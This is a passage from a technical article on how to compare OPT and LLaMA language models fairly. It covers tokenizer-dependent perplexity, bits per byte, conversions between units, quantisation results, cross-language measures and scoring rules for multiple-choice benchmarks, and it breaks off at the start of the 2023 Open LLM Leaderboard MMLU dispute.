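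The cleaner solution is to match windows by text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compared a model that reads raw bytes with a Llama 3.2 model that reads tokens. The byte model received 8,192 bytes at a time and the Llama model received 1,732 tokens, which hold about the same amount of text. For OPT and LLaMA, an evaluator could cut every document into pieces of 7,000 bytes before tokenizing it. Each piece would be about 1,600 tokens for OPT and 1,800 for LLaMA, so both would fit in the window, and both models would predict every character from the same preceding text. Code or tables of figures may need shorter pieces, because LLaMA's tokenizer uses a separate token for every digit.

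### Results by type of text

A single score over mixed text would depend heavily on how much code the evaluator included, since only LLaMA's training data contained a code collection. Reporting a score for each type of text is more informative.

The most thorough collection for this is Paloma, introduced in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023). It draws on 16 sources and covers 546 domains of English and code, including 100 subreddits, 100 programming languages and dozens of academic fields. Magnusson and colleagues found that the variance of perplexity across subsamples of web text was inversely proportional to sample size, so they aimed for about 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source. Anyone making a smaller test set can use those sizes as a rough guide to how much text a stable score needs.

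They also set out rules for a fair comparison. Two of them concern training: remove test text from the training data, and keep the order of the training data the same. Someone comparing OPT with LLaMA can do neither, and can only report the problem. The other three concern testing, and an outsider can mostly follow them:

- sample enough text from every domain
- use the same vocabulary for all models if possible, and bits per byte if not
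- use one implementation for everything, including the handling of long documents

Paloma's own code scores each document separately and splits long ones into non-overlapping pieces.

Magnusson and colleagues found that the same model had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers from one collection and 14 on academic papers from another, although the two overlap in subject. They note that such gaps can come from how the collectors processed the files rather than from how the papers were written. An evaluator who sees a gap like this between OPT and LLaMA should read some of the documents before deciding that one family is worse at science.

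The choice of sources can also bias the result. One of Paloma's sources, RedPajama, is an attempt to reproduce LLaMA's training mixture, so LLaMA has an advantage on it that may not extend to other text. Both families also trained on Wikipedia, the source of WikiText. A later section covers leaked test text more fully.

*Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes a tool that automates this kind of comparison, built by Marin, an open project that trains language models. Each model tokenizes the same UTF-8 documents with its own tokenizer, and the tool reports the gap in bits per byte for each dataset and lists the documents where the models differ most. A positive gap means that the first model is worse. By default, the tool reads at most 256 documents per dataset and 32 KiB of each, which limits the compute needed but makes the score for a single small dataset noisy. It can also score only part of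 each text, such as the answer to a question, with the question given as context.

Two models' tokens can start and end in different places, so the software has to align them to find where in a document the models differ. Marin's design note, *Model Perplexity Gap Finder*, does this by dividing each token's loss evenly among its bytes. If a five-byte token has a loss of 4 nats, each byte gets 0.8. This keeps the document's total loss and bits per byte the same, and lets the software add up losses over any set of bytes, such as all the URLs or all the numbers.

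The even split is only a convention, and it makes very fine comparisons unreliable. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read single bytes with models that read tokens. The byte models had near-zero loss on many bytes and large losses on a few, mostly near the boundaries between chunks of text. Averaging the byte models' losses over the other models' tokens removed most of the difference between the two loss distributions. So if a gap report shows OPT ahead on single spaces, the most likely reason is that the two tokenizers put their boundaries in different places. Gaps over whole words, numbers or URLs are more reliable.

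### Other ways to remove the tokenizer's effect

People faced this problem long before OPT. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces text-based units back to Claude Shannon, who measured the information in English in bits per letter in 1951. Later researchers reported bits per character, perplexity per word and bits per byte, and converted between them to compare models that split text differently. Some old results on enwik8, a standard Wikipedia extract, are labeled "bits per character" but are in bits per byte, so copied figures need checking.

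The OPT paper compares OPT-175B with several dialogue models. Their tokenizers differ, so their perplexities could not be compared directly, and the paper expresses all of them in terms of GPT-2's tokens. OPT already uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so its own scores needed no conversion. On ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 10.8, close to the 10.2 of BlenderBot 1, which was fine-tuned on such conversations. On Wizard of the Internet, where none of the models had trained on the task, OPT-175B did better than BlenderBot 1, with 12.0 against 14.7.

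Taylor and McCoy give a formula for such conversions in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If model B produces n_B tokens from a text and the reference tokenizer produces n_A, then

PPL_B in A's tokens = PPL_B^(n_B / n_A)

In the worked example, this gives 16.4^0.8 = exp(2.24) = 9.4, compared with 11.0 for model A. Taylor and McCoy applied the formula to 18 models on WikiText-2, using the Llama 3 tokenizer as the reference. Google's Gemma tokenizer produced 2.1% more tokens than Llama 3's, Qwen's 3.5% more and Mixtral's 13.8% more. The formula raised Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity by 22%, from 4.10 to 4.99.

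The correction swapped four pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was ahead of Llama 3.2 1B before the correction, with a perplexity of 9.80 against 10.20, but fell behind after it, at 10.63. The other three pairs were Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 4 Scout. The correction therefore matters most when the models are close.

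Five of the six token counts are multiples of 512, and the sixth is four tokens short of one, so the software probably read the text in windows of 512 tokens. That is a small fraction of the context these models can handle, so the scores measure how well the models predict with little context and may not hold for long documents.

Word-level and byte-level perplexity start from the same total loss, divide it by different lengths, and take the exponential. Word-level perplexity divides by the number of words, which the evaluator finds by splitting the text at spaces. Byte-level perplexity divides by the number of bytes. *zip2zip* (2025) defines it equivalently as the ordinary perplexity raised to the power of 1/η, where η is the number of bytes per token. The table applies these measures to the worked example, assuming that the text has 700 words.

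| Measure | Loss divided by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, own tokens | 1,000 for A, 800 for B | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| Perplexity in A's tokens | 1,000 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity in B's tokens | 800 | 20.1 | 16.4 |
| Word-level perplexity | 700 | 30.8 | 24.5 |
| Byte-level perplexity | 4,000 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| Bits per byte | 4,000 (and ln 2) | 0.866 | 0.808 |

Ordinary perplexity is the only measure here that uses a different denominator for each model, and the only one that puts A ahead. The others, including OPT's converted dialogue scores, the Alignment Forum benchmark and Marin's document scores, are the same quantity rescaled, so they always rank two models in the same order.

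The size of B's lead in perplexity still depends on the unit. B's perplexity is 15% lower in A's tokens, 20% lower per word and 4% lower per byte, so "15% lower perplexity" means little without the unit. Bits per byte avoids this problem because the ratio of two models' losses is the same in every unit. B's loss is 6.7% lower whether measured in either model's tokens, words or bytes.

### WikiText scores in compression papers

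Many of the published perplexities for OPT and LLaMA come from research on quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. These papers often list both families, which makes it tempting to compare them directly. *OmniQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports results for both, and some of its WikiText-2 perplexities are below, with the original models at 16 bits.

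| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 10.96 | 11.27 |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 5.77 | 6.15 |
| OPT-13B | 10.12 | 10.20 | 10.47 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 5.17 | 5.44 |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 9.37 | 9.53 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.94 |

Comparing the perplexity of a compressed model with that of the original is valid. The tokenizer, the text and the number of tokens are the same, so any change comes from the compression. LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rises from 5.68 to 5.77 at 4 bits, an increase of 1.6%. Shao and colleagues tuned the compression on segments of WikiText-2, which could make the compressed model look better on that test. On C4, a collection of web pages, the increase is 1.8%, so the effect of this tuning seems small. It is also valid to compare sizes within a family or two compression methods on one model.

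LLaMA-7B's perplexity of 5.68 and OPT-6.7B's 10.86 are not directly comparable because the models use different tokenizers. The two models would have equal loss per byte if LLaMA's tokenizer produced 37% more tokens than OPT's on this text. The earlier estimate, from the two training corpora, was about 15%. If that holds for WikiText-2, LLaMA-7B's perplexity in OPT's tokens would be about 7.4, still far below 10.86. LLaMA-7B therefore probably predicts this text better, but the tokenizer would account for about two-fifths of the apparent gap in loss per token. An exact comparison needs only the two token counts, which take seconds to compute on a laptop.

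Comparing how much compression hurts each family is also risky. At 3 bits, perplexity rises by 0.41 for OPT-6.7B and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B, but loss per token rises by 0.037 nats for OPT and 0.080 for LLaMA, because the same rise in perplexity is a bigger change when the starting perplexity is lower. LLaMA also has more tokens per byte, so the difference per byte is even larger. Both measures show LLaMA losing more, but the raw perplexity differences hide how much more. *JARQ* reports each model's perplexity as a gap from its own 16-bit version, which is a sound way to judge a compression method on one model. These gaps should not be ranked across models with different starting perplexities.

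The same mistake is possible within one developer's series. *Mixed-Precision Graph Neural Quantization for Low Bit Large Language Models* (2025) lists 16-bit perplexities for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B of 5.47 and 5.75 on WikiText-2, and 6.97 and 9.22 on C4. Meta changed the tokenizer between the two models, from a vocabulary of 32,000 to one of about 128,000, so Llama 3 has fewer but harder tokens to predict in the same text. Its higher perplexities therefore don't show that it predicts text worse than Llama 2, and it was trained on far more text. In Marin's experiment to choose a tokenizer for its own models, Llama 3's tokenizer did better than Llama 2's in bits per byte.

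Llama 2's perplexity can be roughly corrected if its tokenizer behaves like Mixtral's, which has the same vocabulary size and produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's on WikiText-2. The correction raises Llama-2-7B's perplexity on that dataset from 5.47 to about 6.9 per Llama 3 token, clearly worse than Llama-3-8B's. On C4, the corrected perplexities are about level, at 9.1 and 9.2. The token ratio may differ between web pages and Wikipedia articles, so settling the C4 comparison requires counting the tokens in C4.

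## What bits per byte does and does not show

Because bits per byte divides a model's loss by the length of the text in bytes, many researchers call it "tokenizer-agnostic", meaning that the choice of tokenizer does not affect it. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest to train very small models, uses the term to justify ranking a model with a 1,024-token vocabulary against one with an 8,192-token vocabulary. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adopts the measure for the same reason.

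Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University disagreed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They accept that bits per byte is a good measure of how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a text. They object when researchers treat it as a measure of the model alone, or as a sign that the model will do better on tasks.

### The score of an untrained model

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a measure that ignored the tokenizer would give all such networks the same score. Under the usual rules for setting a large network's starting parameters, it gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. Every token then costs log₂ V bits. For a text of N tokens and B bytes,

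BPB = (N / B) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't necessarily cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained a byte-pair tokenizer on 10 GB of English web pages, then counted the tokens in another gigabyte at every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million. An untrained model's bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000.

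| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Untrained bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

Near that minimum, each token takes 14.6 bits. Doubling the vocabulary adds one bit per token, so it helps only if the text then needs at least 6.4% fewer tokens. The best vocabulary size also depends on the text. It is 8,271 for code, 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, the score had still not started to rise at a vocabulary size of one million.

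Tokenizers with vocabularies of the same size can also give different untrained scores. SuperBPE is a variant of byte-pair encoding that also merges across word boundaries, so a common phrase can become one token. The SuperBPE release includes a SuperBPE tokenizer and an ordinary one, each with 200,000 tokens. On the same English text, the untrained score is 0.88 bits per byte lower with SuperBPE. Each token contributes 17.6 bits under either tokenizer, so the whole gap comes from SuperBPE producing about 50 fewer tokens per thousand bytes.

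The vocabularies in *Parameter Golf* show the same effect. They average about 2.4 and 3.7 bytes per token, so their untrained scores are about 4.2 and 3.5 bits per byte. For OPT and LLaMA, the vocabulary sizes and the rough estimates of 4.4 and 3.9 bytes per token give untrained scores of about 3.5 and 3.8. OPT would score about 0.3 bits per byte better than LLaMA before any training.

This head start exists because developers build vocabularies from real text. Frequent strings become single tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random is more likely to produce common English than gibberish. A tokenizer that cut text into two-byte blocks would give no head start. It would need 65,536 tokens at 16 bits each, so an untrained model would score 8 bits per byte, the same as with single bytes.

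The untrained scores do not show how much of a model's initial advantage remains after training. Good trained models need less than 1 bit per byte for ordinary English, so training removes most of the untrained score, and subtracting 0.3 from a final gap between OPT and LLaMA would be a mistake.

### Why no measure can remove the tokenizer's effect

One might hope to find a better measure that treats all tokenizers equally. Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties that such a measure should have:

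- **Only the truth scores best.** For a given tokenizer, a model whose predictions match the true distribution of texts gets a better expected score than any other model.
- **Equal predictions get equal scores.** If two models give every text the same probability, they score the same, however their tokenizers split the text.
- **Untrained models tie.**

They prove that no measure can have all three properties if the untrained models make different predictions. The proof uses a source of text that follows the untrained OPT model's predictions exactly. In principle, another model using OPT's tokenizer could copy the untrained LLaMA model's predictions. By the first property, the untrained OPT model must beat this copy, because only the OPT model matches the source. By the second, the copy must score the same as the untrained LLaMA model. The untrained OPT model therefore beats the untrained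 LLaMA model, which contradicts the third property.

The proof covers texts of one fixed length and rescales each untrained model so that its probabilities over those texts add up to one. It also assumes that some model can represent any distribution, which may not be true of a particular network. The proof rules out a perfect measure in principle but does not show how large the tokenizer's effect is for real models.

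Each measure therefore gives up at least one property, and with it the ability to answer some question.

| Measure | Only the truth scores best | Equal predictions, equal scores | Untrained models tie | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | yes | no | no | Which of two models with the same tokenizer predicts better? |
| Bits per byte | yes | yes | no | Which model and tokenizer encode this text in fewer bits? |
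| Bits per byte minus the untrained score | yes | no | yes | How far did training move each model from its starting point? |

Suppose that an OPT model and a LLaMA model both reach 0.85 bits per byte. Measured from their untrained scores, LLaMA would have improved by 3.0 and OPT by 2.7, although they predict the text equally well. That difference might interest someone studying how networks learn. Someone choosing between two released families has to use each model with its own tokenizer, so any head start from the tokenizer is part of what they get, and bits per byte is the right measure.

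Some measures depend on the tokenizer by design. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) scores 56 open models on the bits they save per token relative to the logarithm of the arithmetic they need per token. It counts longer tokens as an advantage because they let a model read or write a page in fewer steps. It also subtracts a constant, 24 bits per token on mixed text, so that models of different sizes in one series score about the same. With that constant, two 7B models at 0.85 bits per byte would save 7.5 and 3.9 bits per token if their tokens averaged 4.4 and 3.9 bytes. The first model would score nearly twice as high, although both predict text equally well. The score may be useful for estimating running costs, but it should not be used to compare how well models predict text.

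### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Schaeffer and Koyejo's second objection is that a lower bits-per-byte score need not mean better performance on tasks. The cleanest test is to change only the tokenizer. Clara Meister came close to this in 2026 by training the same 24-layer network with each of 85 tokenizers, on the same documents in the same order. The models still differ in size, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs larger input and output tables.

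Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's bits per byte on the problems and reference answers of four benchmarks, and compared it with the model's score on each benchmark. Lower bits per byte is better, so if it predicted the scores perfectly, the correlation would be −1.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one | +0.02 | 0.90 |
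| MBPP | write short Python programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | write short Python programs | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | solve school mathematics problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The noise column matters because scores also vary between repeated training runs with the same tokenizer. On MBPP, the differences between tokenizers were only 1.2 times as large as the differences between repeated runs, so no measure could have predicted the scores well. Dividing each correlation by the limit that noise places on it roughly corrects for this, and strengthens GSM8K's correlation to about −0.45, which is still modest. BLiMP, the least noisy benchmark, shows no relationship.

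Tomasz Limisiewicz, whose own work on tokenization Schaeffer and Koyejo criticise, replied that researchers should measure bits per byte on held-out text from the training mixture instead. On these models, that measure predicts GSM8K better, with a rank correlation of −0.65, but it does much worse on MBPP (−0.16) and BLiMP (+0.11). Schaeffer and Koyejo answer that a correlation between loss on one kind of text and a score on another does not show that the loss measures the skill. With multilingual text, the correlation with MBPP reverses to +0.36.

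A developer who needs an early signal that takes little compute can use bits per byte as a predictor without knowing why it works. But it is a weak predictor when the choice is close. Among pairs of tokenizers whose GSM8K scores differ by less than the typical difference between repeated runs, the one with fewer bits per byte on held-out text scored higher 61% of the time.

### Format, decision and rendering

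Schaeffer and Koyejo split an answer's code length, the number of bits the model needs to encode it, into three terms. Let x be the prompt, y the text of the correct answer, c the correct option, and F the event that the model's response is one of the options on offer. Then

−log₂ P(y | x) = −log₂ P(F | x) − log₂ P(c | F, x) − log₂ P(y | c, F, x)

The format term is the loss for giving one of the listed answers instead of some other text. The decision term is the loss for choosing the correct option among them, and the rendering term is the loss for the exact wording. The rendering term is zero when each option is a single string, because there is only one way to write it.

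Suppose a multiple-choice question about the capital of France has the options Paris, Lyon, Nice and Lille. Model A gives these four strings 1/8 of its total probability, and half of that goes to "Paris". The format term is 3 bits and the decision term is 1 bit, for a total of 4 bits. Model B gives most of its probability to full-sentence answers, so the four strings get only 1/64, and half of that also goes to "Paris". Its total is 6 + 1 = 7 bits. Both models choose Paris, so they have the same accuracy on this question, although B's total is nearly twice A's.

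Accuracy depends only on which option is most probable. The format term does not affect it, because that term scales every option's probability by the same factor. Within the decision term, a model that raises the correct option from 50% to 90% lowers its bits per byte without improving its accuracy.

The rendering term matters when a grader accepts many texts. Two correct solutions to a GSM8K problem may use different steps and words to reach the same number. The loss on the reference solution depends partly on its particular wording, which a grader who checks only the number ignores. This is probably one reason for the weak correlations on GSM8K and the programming benchmarks, although nobody can split the loss exactly there because there are too many acceptable answers to sum over.

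The split is exact on multiple-choice benchmarks. Schaeffer and Koyejo applied it to 49 trained models from two collections that vary the tokenizer, scoring them on four benchmarks with both the option letters and the full text of the answers. In all 16 cases, the decision term accounted for less than half of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers. For full-text answers, its share ranged from 3% on ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC, to 46% on HellaSwag.

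In one of the collections, accuracy on ARC-Easy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with the decision term but only −0.37 with the whole code length. MMLU is an exception, with similar correlations for both (−0.43 and −0.47). These models had only about a billion parameters, and all were at chance when scored on option letters. Larger models may put less probability outside the listed options, which would make the format term matter less.

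### Compression and benchmark scores across families

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger link across 31 very different base models, including all four LLaMA sizes but not OPT. The study tested them on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, it measured bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for English, on about 100 million characters of recent text (web pages, Python code or mathematics papers). Every model had the same context of 1,900 tokens.

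The correlation between a model's average bits per character and its average benchmark score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 points. Within each area, the correlation was between −0.935 and −0.953. The mathematics correlation excludes the three Qwen models, which showed signs of having been trained on the benchmark questions.

Huang and colleagues' models differ in far more than their tokenizers. They range from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models usually predict text better and score higher on benchmarks. Size could therefore produce a strong correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores, even if bits per byte were a poor guide to which of two similar models is better.

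Schaeffer and Koyejo found an example of this in research on tokenizers. Some researchers use the unigram-normalised loss, which is the model's loss per token minus the loss of a model that uses only how often each token occurs. Tao and colleagues (2024) defended this measure partly by citing its 0.989 correlation with bits per character across 56 training runs. Those runs used models from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models did better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo read the points off the published graph and subtracted each model size's average from both measures, the correlation fell to 0.057.

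The two measures also led to different choices of vocabulary. For each model size, the unigram-normalised loss was lowest at a vocabulary between about 10,000 and 48,000 tokens, while bits per character was lowest at the largest one tested, about 96,000. The algebra explains how they can disagree:

unigram-normalised loss = (B / N) × (BPB of the model − BPB of the simple model)

The factor B/N, the average number of bytes per token, brings back the dependence on token counts that rules out perplexity.

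The same check on Huang and colleagues' figures gives a less drastic result. Their table for knowledge and common sense groups 19 general-purpose models into four size classes. Subtracting each class's average from both the scores and bits per character weakens the correlation from −0.935 to about −0.58. Excluding Mistral-7B, which does unusually well on both for its size, weakens it further, to about −0.43. Size explains a large part of the link in this area, but a moderate correlation remains.

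For programming, by contrast, the correlation between bits per character on Python code and the average programming score is still about −0.95 among the 11 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Some of these models specialise in code, and others saw little of it in training. Falcon-7B needs 0.393 bits per character and scores 8.5%, while StarCoder2-7B, a code model, needs 0.266 and scores 38.7%. Loss on code reflects how much a model has learned about code, even among models of roughly the same size.

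Bits per byte predicts benchmark scores well when models differ greatly in size or training data, but poorly when they differ only in their tokenizer. OPT and LLaMA were trained on different amounts and types of data, so a large gap between them in bits per byte should come with a large gap in benchmark scores.

A small gap in bits per character means much less. Across the four LLaMA sizes, each reduction of 0.01 bits per character on web text goes with about 1.6 more points on the knowledge benchmarks, which is less than the straight-line fit's typical error of 1.9 points. Reversals are easy to find, such as Llama-2-13B, which needs fewer bits per character than Falcon-40B (0.581 against 0.593) but scores 3 points lower.

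Huang and colleagues also found that the text used to measure bits per byte has to match the benchmarks, since web pages predicted mathematics scores much less well than mathematics papers did. They warn that the link between bits per byte and benchmark scores may not hold for models that have not yet acquired the skill being tested. This may apply to OPT, which scores near chance on MMLU and near zero on HumanEval, so its bits per byte on code could improve without any change in its programming score.

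In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later repeated the programming comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that some models failed because of the format of their answers and that others had been trained on material resembling the benchmarks. They therefore briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 examples in the expected format, until almost none of its answers were empty. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1 on a set of at most 500 Python problems from an extended version of MBPP.

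After this step, and with a wider range of programming tasks and languages, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score was −0.956. This fits the split into format and decision terms, since the link appeared once the models had learned a common answer format. But it is not a clean test, because Xuyang and colleagues changed the benchmarks at the same time, and their models ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The link was noticeably weaker for single tasks, particularly code repair.

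The largest recent comparison is *Uncheatable Eval*, in which Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 models on text from July 2026. They report the compression rate, which is bits per byte as a percentage of the original 8 bits, and found that it improves steadily with model size and correlates closely with MMLU accuracy. The 25 models in their main results range from 0.5 to 36 billion parameters, so size probably contributes to this correlation as well.

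Their results by type of text are more useful for comparing families. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have almost identical overall rates, 6.79% and 6.80%, but Llama has the lower bits per byte on news (0.64 against 0.69) and Qwen has the lower on Python code (0.38 against 0.41).

### The many ways to tokenize one text

The standard calculation leaves out part of a text's probability. A tokenizer splits a text in one way, called the canonical tokenization, but the model could also generate the same characters through other tokens. If the vocabulary contains "cat", "c", "at", "a" and "t", the model could generate "cat" as one token, as "c" and "at", or as three single letters. The text's true probability, called its marginal likelihood, is the sum of the probabilities of all these tokenizations. The standard calculation counts only the canonical one, so it can only overstate the number of bits.

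The size of the error depends on how the model spreads its probability across the possible tokenizations of a text. If the canonical tokenization has a probability of 0.100 and all the others together have 0.002, counting only the canonical one adds 0.03 bits. If the others together have 0.050, it adds 0.58 bits.

Cao and Rimell (2021) and Chirkova and colleagues (2023) studied this problem. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo's summary, the canonical tokenization usually has almost all of the probability, except in text that is unlike the training data or has long, complex words. For OPT and LLaMA, the standard score should therefore be reliable on ordinary English prose. It may be less reliable on code, because OPT's training data included no code collection. If OPT gives more probability to unusual tokenizations of code, the standard score would make it look slightly worse than it is.

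An exact sum is rarely practical for long texts, because each extra character can double the number of possible splits. Some methods convert token probabilities into exact probabilities for bytes or characters, but they are worth the effort mainly when two models are very close, or when the test text is very different from what either model trained on.

### Comparing scores across languages

As Khmer showed, bits per byte is not comparable across languages, because the same meaning takes different numbers of bytes. Suppose a model needs 100 bits each for an English sentence of 100 bytes and its Russian translation of 100 letters. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each in UTF-8, so the translation is 200 bytes long, and the model gets 1.0 bits per byte in English and 0.5 in Russian. The Russian score looks twice as good, although both sentences were equally hard for the model to predict.

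*Apples to Apples* trained 50 small GPT-2 models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, on translations of the same texts. Languages that needed more bytes for these texts tended to have better (lower) bits per byte, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Chinese, which needs few bytes for a given meaning, ranked last. Bits per character had a similar bias (−0.81), as did perplexity, whose ranking followed the number of tokens (−0.93).

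The paper recommends measuring the total loss on each sentence, without dividing by its length, using translations of the same sentences in every language. This measure did not correlate significantly with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* similarly reports bits per sentence alongside bits per byte whenever it compares languages.

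Translations are not a perfect control either. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, point out that a model's loss measures how predictable a particular wording is, which can differ between sentences with the same meaning. "Can you play chess" and "Do you know how to play chess" are both fair translations of one Spanish question, but one may be easier for a model to predict. If the Spanish sentence's loss falls between theirs, which language looks easier depends on the choice of English translation. *Apples to Apples* found that total loss per sentence was more stable across alternative translations than the other measures, but Poelman and de Lhoneux concluded from their experiments that current measures are not universally comparable across languages.

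Bits per byte can be used to compare OPT and LLaMA on the same French text, since both models have to predict the same bytes. Comparing the size of the gap between the models across languages is harder. A gap of 0.05 bits per byte is about 0.05 bits per letter in English but 0.10 in Russian, where each letter takes two bytes in UTF-8. Equal gaps in bits per byte would therefore not mean that LLaMA's lead per letter was equally large in both languages.

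## Scoring multiple-choice questions

Most comparisons of base models rely on multiple-choice tests, because a program can mark them from log-likelihoods without interpreting any generated text. Evaluators compare the log-likelihoods of either the text of each answer or the letters A, B, C and D. The same model's scores can differ by more than 40 points between the two methods, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models.

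### From log-likelihoods to a choice

In answer-text scoring, often called cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. Suppose the question is what a dental patient should wear during an X-ray. The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:", appends " lead apron" and computes the log-likelihood of the added text. The evaluator then repeats this with the same prompt for " breathing mask" and each remaining option. The answer with the highest log-likelihood counts as the model's choice. Four options usually take four runs, but a single-token option doesn't need its own run because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, the run for any other option already gives the probability of every token that could follow the prompt.

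In option-letter scoring, the prompt labels the options A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of those letters as the next token. This takes only one run, and the model can weigh the options against each other, which it needs to do for answers such as "none of the above". But it also has to connect each letter with the text beside it, and weaker base models often can't. The order of the options can also affect the result, so *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) lists them once in their original order and once reversed. Option order doesn't affect answer-text scoring, because the model never sees the other options.

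A hybrid method lists the options but scores the full text of each one. Its scores usually fall between those of the other two.

### Correcting for length and prior probability

A raw log-likelihood favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the total. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes three corrections. Evaluators can divide the total by the number of tokens, divide it by the number of bytes, or subtract the log-likelihood that the answer has without the question:

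score(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a | "Answer:")

The subtraction measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so an answer no longer loses merely because its wording is rare.

The rules can disagree. In the X-ray example, suppose " lead apron" scores −6.0 and " breathing mask" scores −7.5. With their leading spaces they are 11 and 15 bytes long. The first is two tokens, and the second is two or three depending on the tokenizer. After a bare "Answer:", suppose they score −13.0 and −12.0. (All four log-likelihoods are invented.)

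| Rule | " lead apron" | " breathing mask" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | −6.0 | −7.5 | lead apron |
| Per byte | −0.55 | −0.50 | breathing mask |
| Per token, mask cut into 3 | −3.0 | −2.5 | breathing mask |
| Per token, mask cut into 2 | −3.0 | −3.75 | lead apron |
| Prior subtracted | +7.0 | +4.5 | lead apron |

Under the per-token rule, two models that assign the same probability to every string can choose different answers if their tokenizers differ. EleutherAI leaves this rule out of lm-eval for that reason. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), who propose a standard for evaluating base models in *OLMES*, reply that the score only has to rank the answers to one question for one model, so the tokenizer should not matter. That defence is reasonable when testing one model, but not when comparing OPT with LLaMA. *FineWeb2* (2025) uses per-token scores explicitly because all its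 models share a tokenizer.

In practice, it makes little difference whether scores are per token or per character. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models by answer text under all four rules, with five worked examples in each prompt. The average per-character and per-token scores differed by at most 2.3 points on every benchmark. Characters and bytes are nearly the same thing in English. The other choices matter much more, as these averages show.

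| Benchmark | Raw | Per character | Per token | Prior subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 61.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 54.1 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 70.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 49.0 |

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores because rarer words are less probable. *OLMES* gives the example of "Whirlpool bath" and "Bathtub". Subtracting the prior helps when answers have unusual wording, as many do in OpenBookQA (school science), but it does not remove the problem entirely. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical know-how, subtraction lowers the score by 13 points.

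On yes-or-no questions, dividing by length in characters slightly favors "yes", because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

### The rules behind LLaMA's scores

Touvron and colleagues used per-character scores by default and subtracted the prior on OpenBookQA and BoolQ. For RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, they followed GPT-3's setup, which EleutherAI says also subtracts the prior. Unlike GPT-3's developers, they did not subtract it on ARC.

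The difference in scoring rules could account for all of LLaMA-13B's 6-point lead over GPT-3 on ARC-Easy (74.8% to 68.8%), which seemed too large to attribute to prompt wording. All 15 of Gu and colleagues' models scored 5 to 11 points higher on ARC-Easy with the per-character rule than with the prior subtracted. This evidence is indirect, because Gu and colleagues used five worked examples and the LLaMA comparison used none.

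BoolQ scores are even less safe to compare across scoring rules. Subtracting the prior lowers Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 87.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral-7B's stays at 89%.

### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of most of the matched OPT and LLaMA scores quoted earlier, ran every model through lm-eval. In 2023 its users noticed that LLaMA-65B's MMLU score was far below the 63.4% in the LLaMA paper, and that Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, was ahead of it. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to three programs that all claimed to measure MMLU:

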